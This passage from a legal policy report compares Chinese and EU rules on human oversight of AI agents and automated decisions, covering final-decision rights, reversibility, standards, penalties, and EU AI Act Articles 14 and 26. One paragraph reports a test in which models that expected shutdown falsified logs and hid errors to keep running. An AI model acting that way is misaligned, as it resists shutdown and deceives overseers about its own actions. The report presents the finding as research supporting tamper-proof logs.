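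It is also unclear who counts as the user in an office. The employee who instructs the agent, the manager who pays for it and the IT department that holds the password could all claim the right to make the final decision, and they may disagree. As with the ethics review, the customer and the supplier have no claim to that right.

### The final decision over a finished action

Point 6 raises a puzzle about time. If the agent paid the bill yesterday, what is left for the user to decide?

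One answer is that the user decides what the agent may do in future. She can read the record, withdraw the agent's access to the account and complain to the developer. This fits the wording and may be enough for small payments, but it is a poor remedy when 40,000 yuan is missing.

A better answer is that the user must be able to reverse what the agent has done. Point 2 of the Opinions gives this some support, because it calls for tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. A developer can easily make many actions reversible. For example, the agent can move mail to a folder instead of deleting it, and save the old version of a file before changing it. But the developer cannot make a customer give up an offer they have accepted, or make a fraudster return the money taken from an account.

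The user has to make the final decision before those actions happen. The most workable reading of point 6 is that an agent may act alone only where the user can still reverse the result, and that anything irreversible needs the user's approval or at least a delay in which she can object. For example, the agent could queue each payment for an hour and send the user a message. Point 10 of the Opinions supports this reading, since it calls for people and machines to review and intercept risky actions together. The departments didn't spell this out, though, and a delay has drawbacks, because some suppliers want immediate payment and a user who gets forty such messages a day will soon stop reading them.

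Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts worry less than their American colleagues about agents escaping control, because people can always impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown. These limits cap the damage, but users still need accurate records to judge whether an action within the limits was the right one.

An agent's own records may be inaccurate. Concordia AI describes a test by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile, who gave ten leading models tasks they could complete only by acting maliciously. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When an agent had reason to think someone might shut it down, it falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so an ordinary office agent should do much better.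 But a developer who takes the right to know seriously would keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

Recovery looks more promising in the laboratory. A team at Tianjin University built a system called AIR that detects incidents while an agent is running, guides the agent through containment and repair, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage, according to the same newsletter, but repairing files on a test computer is easier than getting money back from a stranger.

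### What the agent Opinions oblige anyone to do

The Opinions have no penalty clause and no date of entry into force. At the end of the document, the departments assign the work to themselves and to other authorities. The verbs in the translation show that little of the document applies directly to developers.

| Subject | Wording | Effect on developers now |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to block and undo an agent's wrong actions (point 2) | "Develop" | None |
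| The three kinds of decision (point 6) | "Clearly define", "ensure" | No separate duty, but a strong hint about future rules |
| Built-in rules and guardrails (point 7) | "Develop" | None |
| Traceable records in key uses (point 7) | "Explore" | None |
| A system for evaluating agents' security (point 8) | "Explore" | None |
| Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors (point 11) | "Implement", in accordance with laws and standards | Whatever the sector's regulator orders |
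| Industry rules (point 13) | "Encourage" | Voluntary |

Point 6 uses firmer verbs than the points around it, and a company would be wrong to ignore it. But the verbs have no subject, so it is unclear who is to "ensure" that users keep the final decision. It could be the developer, the app store or the ministry that writes the next rule.

Commentators have often made the Opinions sound stricter than they are. Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* called them one of two "binding" regulations that China activated on 15 July 2026, the day the rules on companion chatbots took effect. *China's new AI rules*, by the lawyer Sarah Zhao, may have added to the confusion by presenting the ethics, agent and chatbot documents together as a milestone of July 2026, although the ethics and agent documents came out in the spring.

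Point 11 is the part most likely to affect companies soon. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. Filing would give officials information about an agent before or during its use, and testing would show whether it works as described. A recall would be the strongest measure, because it removes the product for all users. The Opinions don't explain how to recall software, but presumably the provider would have to switch off or replace the faulty version. All three measures give control to the state and the provider, and a user who is happy with a recalled agent would have no say.

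The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. A reasonable first guess is healthcare, transport, media and public security, for which the Opinions support mandatory standards elsewhere in the text. For low-risk areas such as entertainment and office work, they favor self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and self-regulation.

The office agent would therefore start in the lighter category, even though it can make payments. The problem with sorting agents by where people use them is that an agent that only summarises a hospital's meeting minutes could face more scrutiny than one with access to a company's bank account. The Opinions also mention "potential impacts" as a criterion, which a regulator could use to move the office agent into a stricter category.

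The state's most forceful action on agents that spring concerned their ownership. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that, just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The decision has more to do with indigenous controllability than with human control, but it also shows that the authorities can act quickly on agents when they have a binding rule to use.

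### Standards and pacts since May 2026

China's first firm rules for agents will probably come in a mandatory national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求). The country's standards administration approved the project to write it in July 2026. According to a report on Xinhua's website, the CAC is the responsible authority, and China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency centre are the lead drafters. The standard is to cover agents offered to the public. It is meant to turn general safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. The risks it is meant to address include information leaks, permissions out of control (权限失控), misuse of tools, and agents that depart from what the user intended.

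Approval only starts the drafting of the standard, so no company has to comply with it yet. The report is therefore premature in calling it the world's first mandatory standard for agent security. The finished standard may also not cover a company that builds an invoice agent for its own accounts department, since the public never uses the product. But if the drafters include a test for confirmation before payments, point 6 would become mandatory for the agents that most people use.

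A 90-page report from TC260 identifies 11 security threats to agents and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Concordia AI found that the report deals mainly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms".

Other standards are about making agents identifiable. In June 2026 China released seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and call on outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the aim as cutting costs and improving security so that more businesses adopt agents. An identity for each agent would help a company find out which agent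 sent an offer and whose agent it was, but wouldn't help anyone stop the offer. A draft standard for classifying and grading the security risks of AI applications followed in July (China Briefing, 2026, *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard*). A grading system might deal with the low-risk office agent if the grade depends on what an agent can do. In September the government published version 3.0 of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily discussed in connection with agents (2026, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*).

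Companies have meanwhile taken up the invitation to regulate themselves. Baidu and other internet firms joined a pact on agents and personal information in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a broader convention on the development of agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include trust mechanisms, security, internal governance and user protection, but also connecting agents to one another and putting more of them into factories and shops. The list does not include the user's final decision over an agent's actions, which the Opinions had proposed six months earlier. The signatories may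 regard it as part of user protection, though the summary of that item mentions only privacy and consumer rights.

### TC260's ethics guideline

TC260 published its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, numbered TC260-005, on 19 May 2026. Some sources give earlier dates because they refer to the draft. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) dates the draft 17 April and gives 26 April as the deadline for comments.

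The guideline "does not create new rules", according to *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* by SESEC, a project that the EU co-finances to follow Chinese standards. It is a reference document that collects existing law and common industry practice, mainly for smaller companies, and it ranks below even a recommended national standard.

However, the TC260-005 guidelines are more explicit about human control than the binding measures. The draft listed "weakening of human control" among the main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*. In the final version, TC260 calls for "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" at key stages, according to Jiang and Shi's *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (2026). That wording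 would fit easily into a Western text on human oversight. The committee's summary, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), includes human control among its "minimum requirements", although the guidelines are not binding.

The summary divides duties among developers, service providers and users. Developers should keep systems transparent, controllable and traceable, and shouldn't pursue performance figures alone. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. Users should, among other things, use AI rationally. One piece of the advice, as worded in Mok's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), is to avoid "blind reliance on AI" and keep human judgement. For the invoice agent, the developer would build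 the pause button, the provider would have someone ready to press it, and the clerk would open the invoice before approving it. The guideline includes financial activities among its five key scenarios, whereas the agent Opinions put office work in the low-risk group, so TC260 seems to take payments more seriously.

### Penalties and liability

A developer who skips the ethics review breaks a binding rule, but the measures don't set a fine for it. Under Article 32, the authorities punish violations using other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The penalty is easy to identify if there was also a data leak, but much less obvious if the only failure is that the committee never asked whether users could intervene.

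Neither Geopolitechs nor Concordia AI reports a penalty under the ethics measures. But both wrote soon after the measures were published, so the lack of reported penalties doesn't show that the authorities are ignoring the rules.

*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom humanlike agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the companion chatbot rules took effect on 15 July 2026. This was early compliance with a separate set of rules, not enforcement, and no regulator had fined anyone. The companies' motives are uncertain. Doubao called the change a "product adjustment", and an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies might also want to cut spending on features that earn little. Some users who had kept these agents for company objected to losing them.

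The courts may put more pressure on developers than the regulators do. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which the provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But according to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take compared with its user. This gives a developer a reason to build in the confirmation step that the Opinions only suggest. If an agent sends 40,000 yuan to a fraudster because its developer let it accept new account numbers without asking anyone, a court is likely to look for fault in the missing step.

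## When can people in China refuse an automated decision or ask for a human?

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse an important decision that a company has made about them by automated means alone. It also lets them ask for an explanation. It is the broadest Chinese rule on refusing automated decisions, but courts have only begun to interpret it. Most related rules impose duties on companies and professionals. Apps must let users switch recommendations off, companion chatbots must respond when a user is in danger, and judges, doctors and drivers must keep making their own decisions. These duties usually don't give the public a right to demand a human.

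| Rule | Who benefits | Who must comply | What the person can expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Anyone whose personal data go into the decision | Companies and, in theory, state bodies | An explanation, and a decision not made by automation alone | Request, complaint or lawsuit |
| Recommendation rules, 2022 | App users | Platforms | A way to switch off personalised recommendations | Complaint; fines for the platform |
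| The same rules, on work | Couriers and drivers | Platforms | Algorithms that respect pay and rest | Mainly labour law |
| Human-like AI measures, 2026 | Users of companion chatbots | Providers | An easy exit, and help in a crisis | Complaint; fines for the provider |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, 2022 | Parties to a case | Courts | A judgment by a judge | Appeal |
| Online medicine rules, 2022 | Patients | Doctors and online hospitals | A prescription from a doctor | Complaint or damages claim |
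| Traffic law | Other road users | Drivers; in some cities, owners of driverless cars | Someone who is liable for a crash | Insurance and damages |

### The right to refuse in Article 24

The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) took effect on 1 November 2021. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. Article 24 requires companies to make such decisions transparently and fairly, and bars them from charging customers unreasonably different prices. It also requires them to give people who receive automated marketing either an easy way to refuse it or an option not based on their personal characteristics.

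The last paragraph of the article lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests (对个人权益有重大影响). It also lets them refuse such a decision if it was made "only by means of automated decision-making" (仅通过自动化决策的方式).

If an online lender's program rejects a shopkeeper's application for a 50,000 yuan loan, she can ask the lender why, and she can refuse the decision if no person took part in it. It is less clear what happens next, because the article sets no deadline, doesn't require a human to make a new decision, and doesn't say what the human must know about lending. The natural reading is that an employee has to look at her application, since her refusal would otherwise still leave her without a loan, but the employee could reject it again.

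The word "only" (仅) is the easiest part for a company to exploit. If a lender's employee clicks "confirm" on 300 rejections a day, the lender can argue that none of them was fully automated, so applicants have no right to refuse them. The right to an explanation is harder to evade because "only" doesn't appear in that part of the sentence.

"Major impact" is also undefined. A decision about a loan or a job would surely qualify, and one suspending a shopping account might. The article protects only individuals, so a limited company can't use it when the invoice agent rejects its bill. A self-employed electrician could try to use it, especially if the agent had assessed his trustworthiness.

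Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), a lawyers' guide, describes a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. This wording comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and slightly overstates the Chinese right. Under the Chinese text, the person has to refuse the decision, so a lender can automate every rejection and leave it to applicants to object.

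The shopkeeper starts by writing to the lender, which must have a convenient channel for such requests and must give reasons if it refuses. She can then sue or complain to the authorities. If she claims damages, the lender must prove it was not at fault, which helps her because the evidence is on the lender's computers. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

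Companies must also assess the risks before they start making automated decisions and, according to Baker McKenzie, keep a record for three years. That record could be useful in court. But according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the legislature did not settle whether the public would see these assessments or how platforms would be liable.

### What courts have done with Article 24

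Liu and Zhao (2024), writing from a district court in Shanghai in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, find the article hard to apply because its wording on explanations is vague and courts have no settled standards for reviewing them. They propose that judges develop the standards themselves. A judge would first decide whether the decision's impact was major, then whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable, how detailed it had to be in the circumstances, and what liability follows under ordinary civil law.

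The Beijing Internet Court has come close to this approach. In a case it published in September 2025, a platform had hidden a user's post and suspended the account after its software classified the post as unlabeled AI-generated text. The judges held that the platform owed the user a reasonable explanation of the result and had failed to give one, so it had to withdraw the penalty. But the dispute was about the user's contract with the platform, and the court largely did not address the right to refuse.

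Some platforms in China anger consumers by charging loyal customers more, a practice called 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regular customers". Wen and Zhu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, regard Article 24's ban on unreasonable price differences as the central provision against it, but report that consumers have very rarely won lawsuits. Platforms have also found new methods, such as excluding regular customers from special offers.

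In July 2021, shortly before the law took effect, a court in Shaoxing relied on consumer law to order the travel site Ctrip to compensate a woman who had paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room listed at about 1,378 yuan. She had seen the hotel's own price when she checked out. Most customers never see what other people paid, so they have little evidence to show a judge.

### Decisions by the state

The right to refuse may not work in practice against a government office. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state organs, with a section of special provisions for them, and the country study *China* (2026) concludes that public agencies in theory have the same duties as companies, including the duty to honor the right to refuse. The study identifies implementation as the biggest difficulty and reports no lawsuit by a citizen so far.

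China also has no separate law on automated administrative decisions. Wang, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, writes that no national legislation defines them and that the Chinese expression for them remains an academic term. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用*, an article on automation in government, calls the right to refuse roughly constructed and inflexible. It proposes a compromise between banning automated decisions outright and giving each citizen a full right to reject them. Because this is a proposal for how the law should develop, citizens can't rely on it when dealing with a tax office, for example.

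The remedies also differ, since the 50-million-yuan fines are aimed at companies. If a state organ neglects its duties under the data law, the statute's first remedy is for a higher authority to order it to correct the fault, and the officials responsible may also be disciplined.

Older administrative law may help more. When a traffic camera records a car running a red light, Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires the authority to check the record before using it as evidence. The driver may look up and contest the record, and can then ask for administrative reconsideration or sue. These protections do not include a right to refuse the use of the camera.

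### Switching off recommendations

App users gained a much simpler right in March 2022, when provisions on recommendation algorithms from the CAC and three other departments took effect. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the provisions cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, generated content and dispatch algorithms, and require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations and to explain the basic logic behind them.

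Users can turn off algorithmic recommendations without giving a reason or showing harm, and the platform must then stop them at once. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels the platform has attached to them, such as "new parent" or "likes luxury cars". A platform that refuses to comply risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

The user usually gets another algorithm instead. A video app can, for example, rank clips by popularity, which treats everyone alike but involves no more human judgement than before. The option protects people from profiling but does not give them a human editor.

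### Couriers and dispatch algorithms

Delivery platforms use algorithms to decide which courier gets an order, how many minutes the delivery may take and what happens if it is late. Article 20 of the 2022 provisions requires platforms that dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that govern orders, pay, working time, rewards and penalties. In July 2021, the market regulator and six other bodies had already told food-delivery platforms to relax delivery times where appropriate and not to use the "strictest algorithm" (最严算法) to assess couriers.

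None of this lets a courier reject a dispatch decision and have a manager make it instead. If the app allows 28 minutes for a delivery that needs 35, he can complain to the platform, but the article on workers gives him no right to reach a person who can change the time. The fine for ignoring the switch-off option doesn't apply to that article, so the authorities have to enforce it through other laws. The courier may have to go through labour arbitration or the courts, where he might first have to prove that the platform employs him.

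Article 24 of the data law may be more useful to a courier if the platform suspends his account. The decision rests on his personal data and ends his income, so it would be hard to argue that the impact is minor. He could ask for an explanation and refuse a decision that nobody at the platform had looked at. But a courier who lives on daily earnings can't wait months for a court to decide what counts as a decision made "only" by automated means.

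### Why a human no longer has to take over in a crisis

The CAC's draft measures on human-like AI of 27 December 2025 required providers to have a person take over the conversation (由人工接管对话) when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The takeover requirement was the clearest guarantee of a human in recent Chinese AI rules, but it was dropped before the rules took effect.

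The CAC and four other departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The drafters removed the requirement for a human takeover, which Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* lists among several rigid requirements that they relaxed. Article 13 now requires "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding assistance", along with prompt contact with the guardian or emergency contact. A provider could still have a trained employee join the conversation, but it could also send a hotline number by automatic message and call the emergency contact.

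There were practical reasons to drop the requirement. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) described the draft requirement as striking and logistically complicated. A large app would need trained staff around the clock, and enough of them to deal with false alarms. They also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. That is a serious objection to a sudden takeover, but a weaker one to letting the user choose whether to talk to a human, an option the final measures don't require either.

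The crisis duty grew in other respects. The draft required calming messages and details of professional help when a user's property was at risk. The final text requires a provider to intervene and contact someone if it discovers that a user is suffering a major financial loss, as it must for a threat to life. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) see this as a minimum responsibility to recognise and respond to risks, so that a provider can no longer treat its chatbot as a tool that passively produces text.

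The user has little control over that intervention. Providers must protect privacy while they look for signs of danger, but Article 13 doesn't require the user's consent before the provider calls a relative. The provider may therefore call the family of someone who confided in a chatbot because they couldn't talk to their family.

Users have a firmer right to end the interaction. Under Article 19, they can do so with a button, a spoken command or a keyword, and the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. The draft limited this right to "emotional companionship" services, but the final version covers every service under the measures. Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use.

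These measures apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They expressly exclude ordinary customer service, so they don't help the people who most often want a human, such as bank customers who can't get past an automated menu.

Users of a companion service can complain to the provider, which must publish its complaints procedure and a time limit for replying. The authorities decide on any punishment. Latham & Watkins puts the fines at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to correct the fault, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan where a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The maximum, about $30,000, is trivial for ByteDance, but an order to stop the service would not be. Singer and Sheehan contrast this enforcement by the authorities with California's companion chatbot law, which lets users sue for damages.

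For many users, the first effect of China's AI companion measures was losing the companions they had built in Doubao and Qwen. They had ten days' notice, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, and some had modelled their companion on a dead relative. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its companions on 30 June. The measures require advance notice when a service ends but don't let users require the provider to continue it. Smaller apps kept running, so people who wanted a companion could move to them, but these apps have less money to spend on crisis staff.

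### Judges

The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts bars AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances (人工智能都不得代替法官裁判). AI results can serve only as a reference, and judges make the decisions and bear the responsibility. Users of the courts' AI may decide whether to accept its help and may stop using it at any time.

The opinion therefore protects a judge's authority over the software very well, but it gives less protection to the parties to a lawsuit. If a defendant suspects that the judge copied an AI draft, the opinion gives them no right to see the draft or to learn whether there was one. They can appeal, but they would have to challenge the judgment for an error of law, fact or procedure, as they would if the judge had written every word.

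Judges also find it harder to stay independent of the software in practice than on paper. The same opinion supports using AI for court management, including warnings when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge can ignore such a warning but may have to justify the departure to a superior, which would make it easier to follow the software. Chen (2025), in *司法自动化决策的纾困原理与算法解释权路径展开*, argues that the right to an explanation should cover automated decisions in the courts before, during and after a case. That would help defendants more than the present opinion does, but it is still only a scholar's proposal.

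### Doctors

Chinese medical rules come closest to a flat ban on automated decisions. The health authorities' 2022 trial rules on internet diagnosis and treatment bar AI software from posing as a doctor or replacing one in treating a patient, and require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription. They strictly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically (严禁使用人工智能等自动生成处方).

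The ban clearly applies when software issues a prescription seconds after a patient asks for an antibiotic. It is less clear whether it applies when software prepares the prescription and a doctor signs it, because the doctor has formally prescribed the drug even if she signed without reading. The safest reading is that the software may supply information but the doctor chooses the drug and the dose.

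The Law on Doctors requires doctors in ordinary hospitals to examine patients personally before treating them or signing medical certificates. AI can mark a shadow on a lung scan, but a doctor has to make the diagnosis. This requirement doesn't give patients the right to refuse the software, and they may never learn that it analyzed the scan first.

A patient who is harmed can claim damages from the hospital. The Civil Code presumes that a hospital was at fault if it broke the rules on diagnosis and treatment, so an automatic prescription would weaken the hospital's defence. The patient would still have to show that the drug caused the harm. Companion chatbots that also provide healthcare must follow the health regulators' rules under Article 31 of the human-like AI measures, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation. For robots in care and medicine, Duan and colleagues consider the boundary between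 human and machine decisions still unsettled.

### Drivers and driverless cars

For drivers, human control is mostly an obligation. The Ministry of Public Security said in July 2025 that the "intelligent driving" systems then on sale in China only assisted the driver, who remained ultimately responsible. A driver using such a system must keep watching the road and be ready to take over, and can't blame the system if the car runs a red light.

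The Supreme People's Court confirmed this in a February 2026 guiding case, which lower courts should consult in similar cases. The court treated a drunk man as the driver even though he had turned on driver assistance, used a device to simulate hands on the wheel, and moved to the passenger seat.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the car is supposed to drive itself. In December 2025 MIIT approved two models with conditional automation for set roads in Beijing and Chongqing. The system drives these cars, but the driver must take over when alerted, so the driver can stop watching the road but can't fall asleep. National traffic statutes were written for human drivers, the gap that Ding described, and some cities have made their own rules. Under Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, if the car has a driver, the driver pays for damage that is the car's fault. If a fully autonomous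 car has no driver, its owner or manager pays, and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. An injured pedestrian therefore knows whom to sue without having to prove what went wrong in the software.

Passengers have no general right to a human driver. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 guide on automated vehicles requires a driver or safety officer on all buses and on taxis that are not fully autonomous. Fully autonomous taxis may use remote safety officers if the city agrees. There must be at least one officer for every three cars, so one car may have to wait if two need help at once.

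## What does EU law require of the people who oversee an AI system?

The EU AI Act makes companies and public bodies responsible for human oversight. The provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can understand, override and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the skill and authority to do it. Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018.

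The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Paying bills is in neither annex, so a European company could run the invoice agent without assigning anyone to watch it. But scoring individuals' credit is a high-risk use. If the shopkeeper whose loan application was rejected by a lender's software lived in Lyon, someone at the lender would normally have to oversee that software from December 2027.

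### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online guide to the Act). The legislators did not define "effectively". A screen that shows a loan officer only a score and a "confirm" button would probably fail, but a provider and a court may well differ on how much more it has to show.

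Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore can't excuse a scoring system trained on bad data by saying that an employee checks the results. The aim is also narrower than the Chinese principle, because Article 14 treats oversight as one safety measure among several, while Chinese officials present human control as something to preserve at all times.

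Article 14(3) ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of the credit-scoring software could stop it from sending a refusal when the score is close to the threshold. It could also specify that a second employee at the lender re-examine fifty refusals a week. Either way, the provider has to work out the measures before it sells the system, so the lender should not have to invent its own.

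In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE puts the provider's duty more strongly, saying that providers must build in constraints the system cannot override and that the system should guide people on when and how to intervene. Both points come from the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

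The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can do five things.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice faults | The loan officer knows that scores are unreliable for people new to the country, and notices when refusals double overnight |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She has seen cases in which colleagues confirmed obvious errors |
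| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 62 is an estimated chance of repayment and not a mark for good character |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants the loan despite a low score |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts the scoring, and staff take over the waiting applications |

The provider has to enable all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it may offer less where the risk is low. Because these are abilities, the provider has to make an override possible but doesn't have to show that anyone ever uses it.

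Point (b) is the least demanding requirement because it covers only awareness of automation bias, and a loan officer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The legislators could instead have required providers to measure how often overseers catch errors planted as a test.

Point (d) is much stronger because it applies "in any particular situation". If the provider let the officer override scores above 50 but locked the rest, it would struggle to meet that requirement. The power to reverse an output has the same problem as the user's final decision in China's agent Opinions, which is that some results can't be undone. A lender can reverse a refusal the next morning, but that is little help to the shopkeeper if she has already borrowed elsewhere at twice the rate.

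In point (e), the words "safe state" matter more than the stop button. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as an example in its guide to Article 14. A pump that just stops may harm the patient, so its safe state might be a fixed dose that a doctor has set, with an alarm. The provider has to decide in advance what should happen after someone presses the button.

These provisions are more exact than the controllability check in China's ethics review. They also give the abilities to the people the deployer assigns to oversight, whereas the 2021 Chinese norms gave similar rights to humankind. But the shopkeeper in Lyon is not one of these overseers, so Article 14 gives her no power to stop the system.

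### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to someone on its list of banned fans, at least two such people must each confirm the match before a guard can turn her away because of it.

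"Separately" should mean that the second person doesn't simply see the first person's answer and agree with it. The Act does not explain how to ensure this.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate. A mistaken match probably does the most damage in these areas, because it can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police run recordings through a biometric system after the event, Article 26(10) forbids them to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. At least one person therefore has to make the decision, even where a country has dropped the requirement for two checks.

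### What the deployer must give its overseers

Article 26(2), the Act's main rule about overseers, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Authority is the easiest of the four to grant only on paper. If the loan officer needs her manager's signature to override a refusal but not to confirm one, she has a good reason not to use her authority. Support presumably includes time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per day, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A lender could therefore give one trained officer 300 refusals a day to review, and a regulator would have to argue from the general word "support" that this was too many.

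The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. A shopkeeper scored by such a system would learn that software had scored her, but not necessarily who was overseeing it or whether that person had looked at her case.

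A deployer needs to understand an AI system to oversee it, but even the provider may not fully understand it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a hiring system built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider of such a system is responsible for its compliance, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. In that case the employer lacks the information too, and its recruiters may struggle to oversee the system meaningfully. Training recruiters won't fix this if neither the provider nor the employer can explain why the model ranked one applicant above another.

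Providers and deployers that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Article 99 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized firms and, since July 2026, to slightly larger ones called small mid-caps, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. Each country decides to what extent it fines its own public authorities, so a welfare office that leaves oversight to an untrained clerk might pay nothing.

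These fines do not apply to the loan officer herself. If she confirms a refusal without reading it, the authorities would ask whether the lender chose, trained and supported her properly.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan is a standard example. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

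A company that relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision about someone must let that person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This is the clearest right to human intervention in EU law. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse an automated decision but doesn't explicitly require a human to then review the case.

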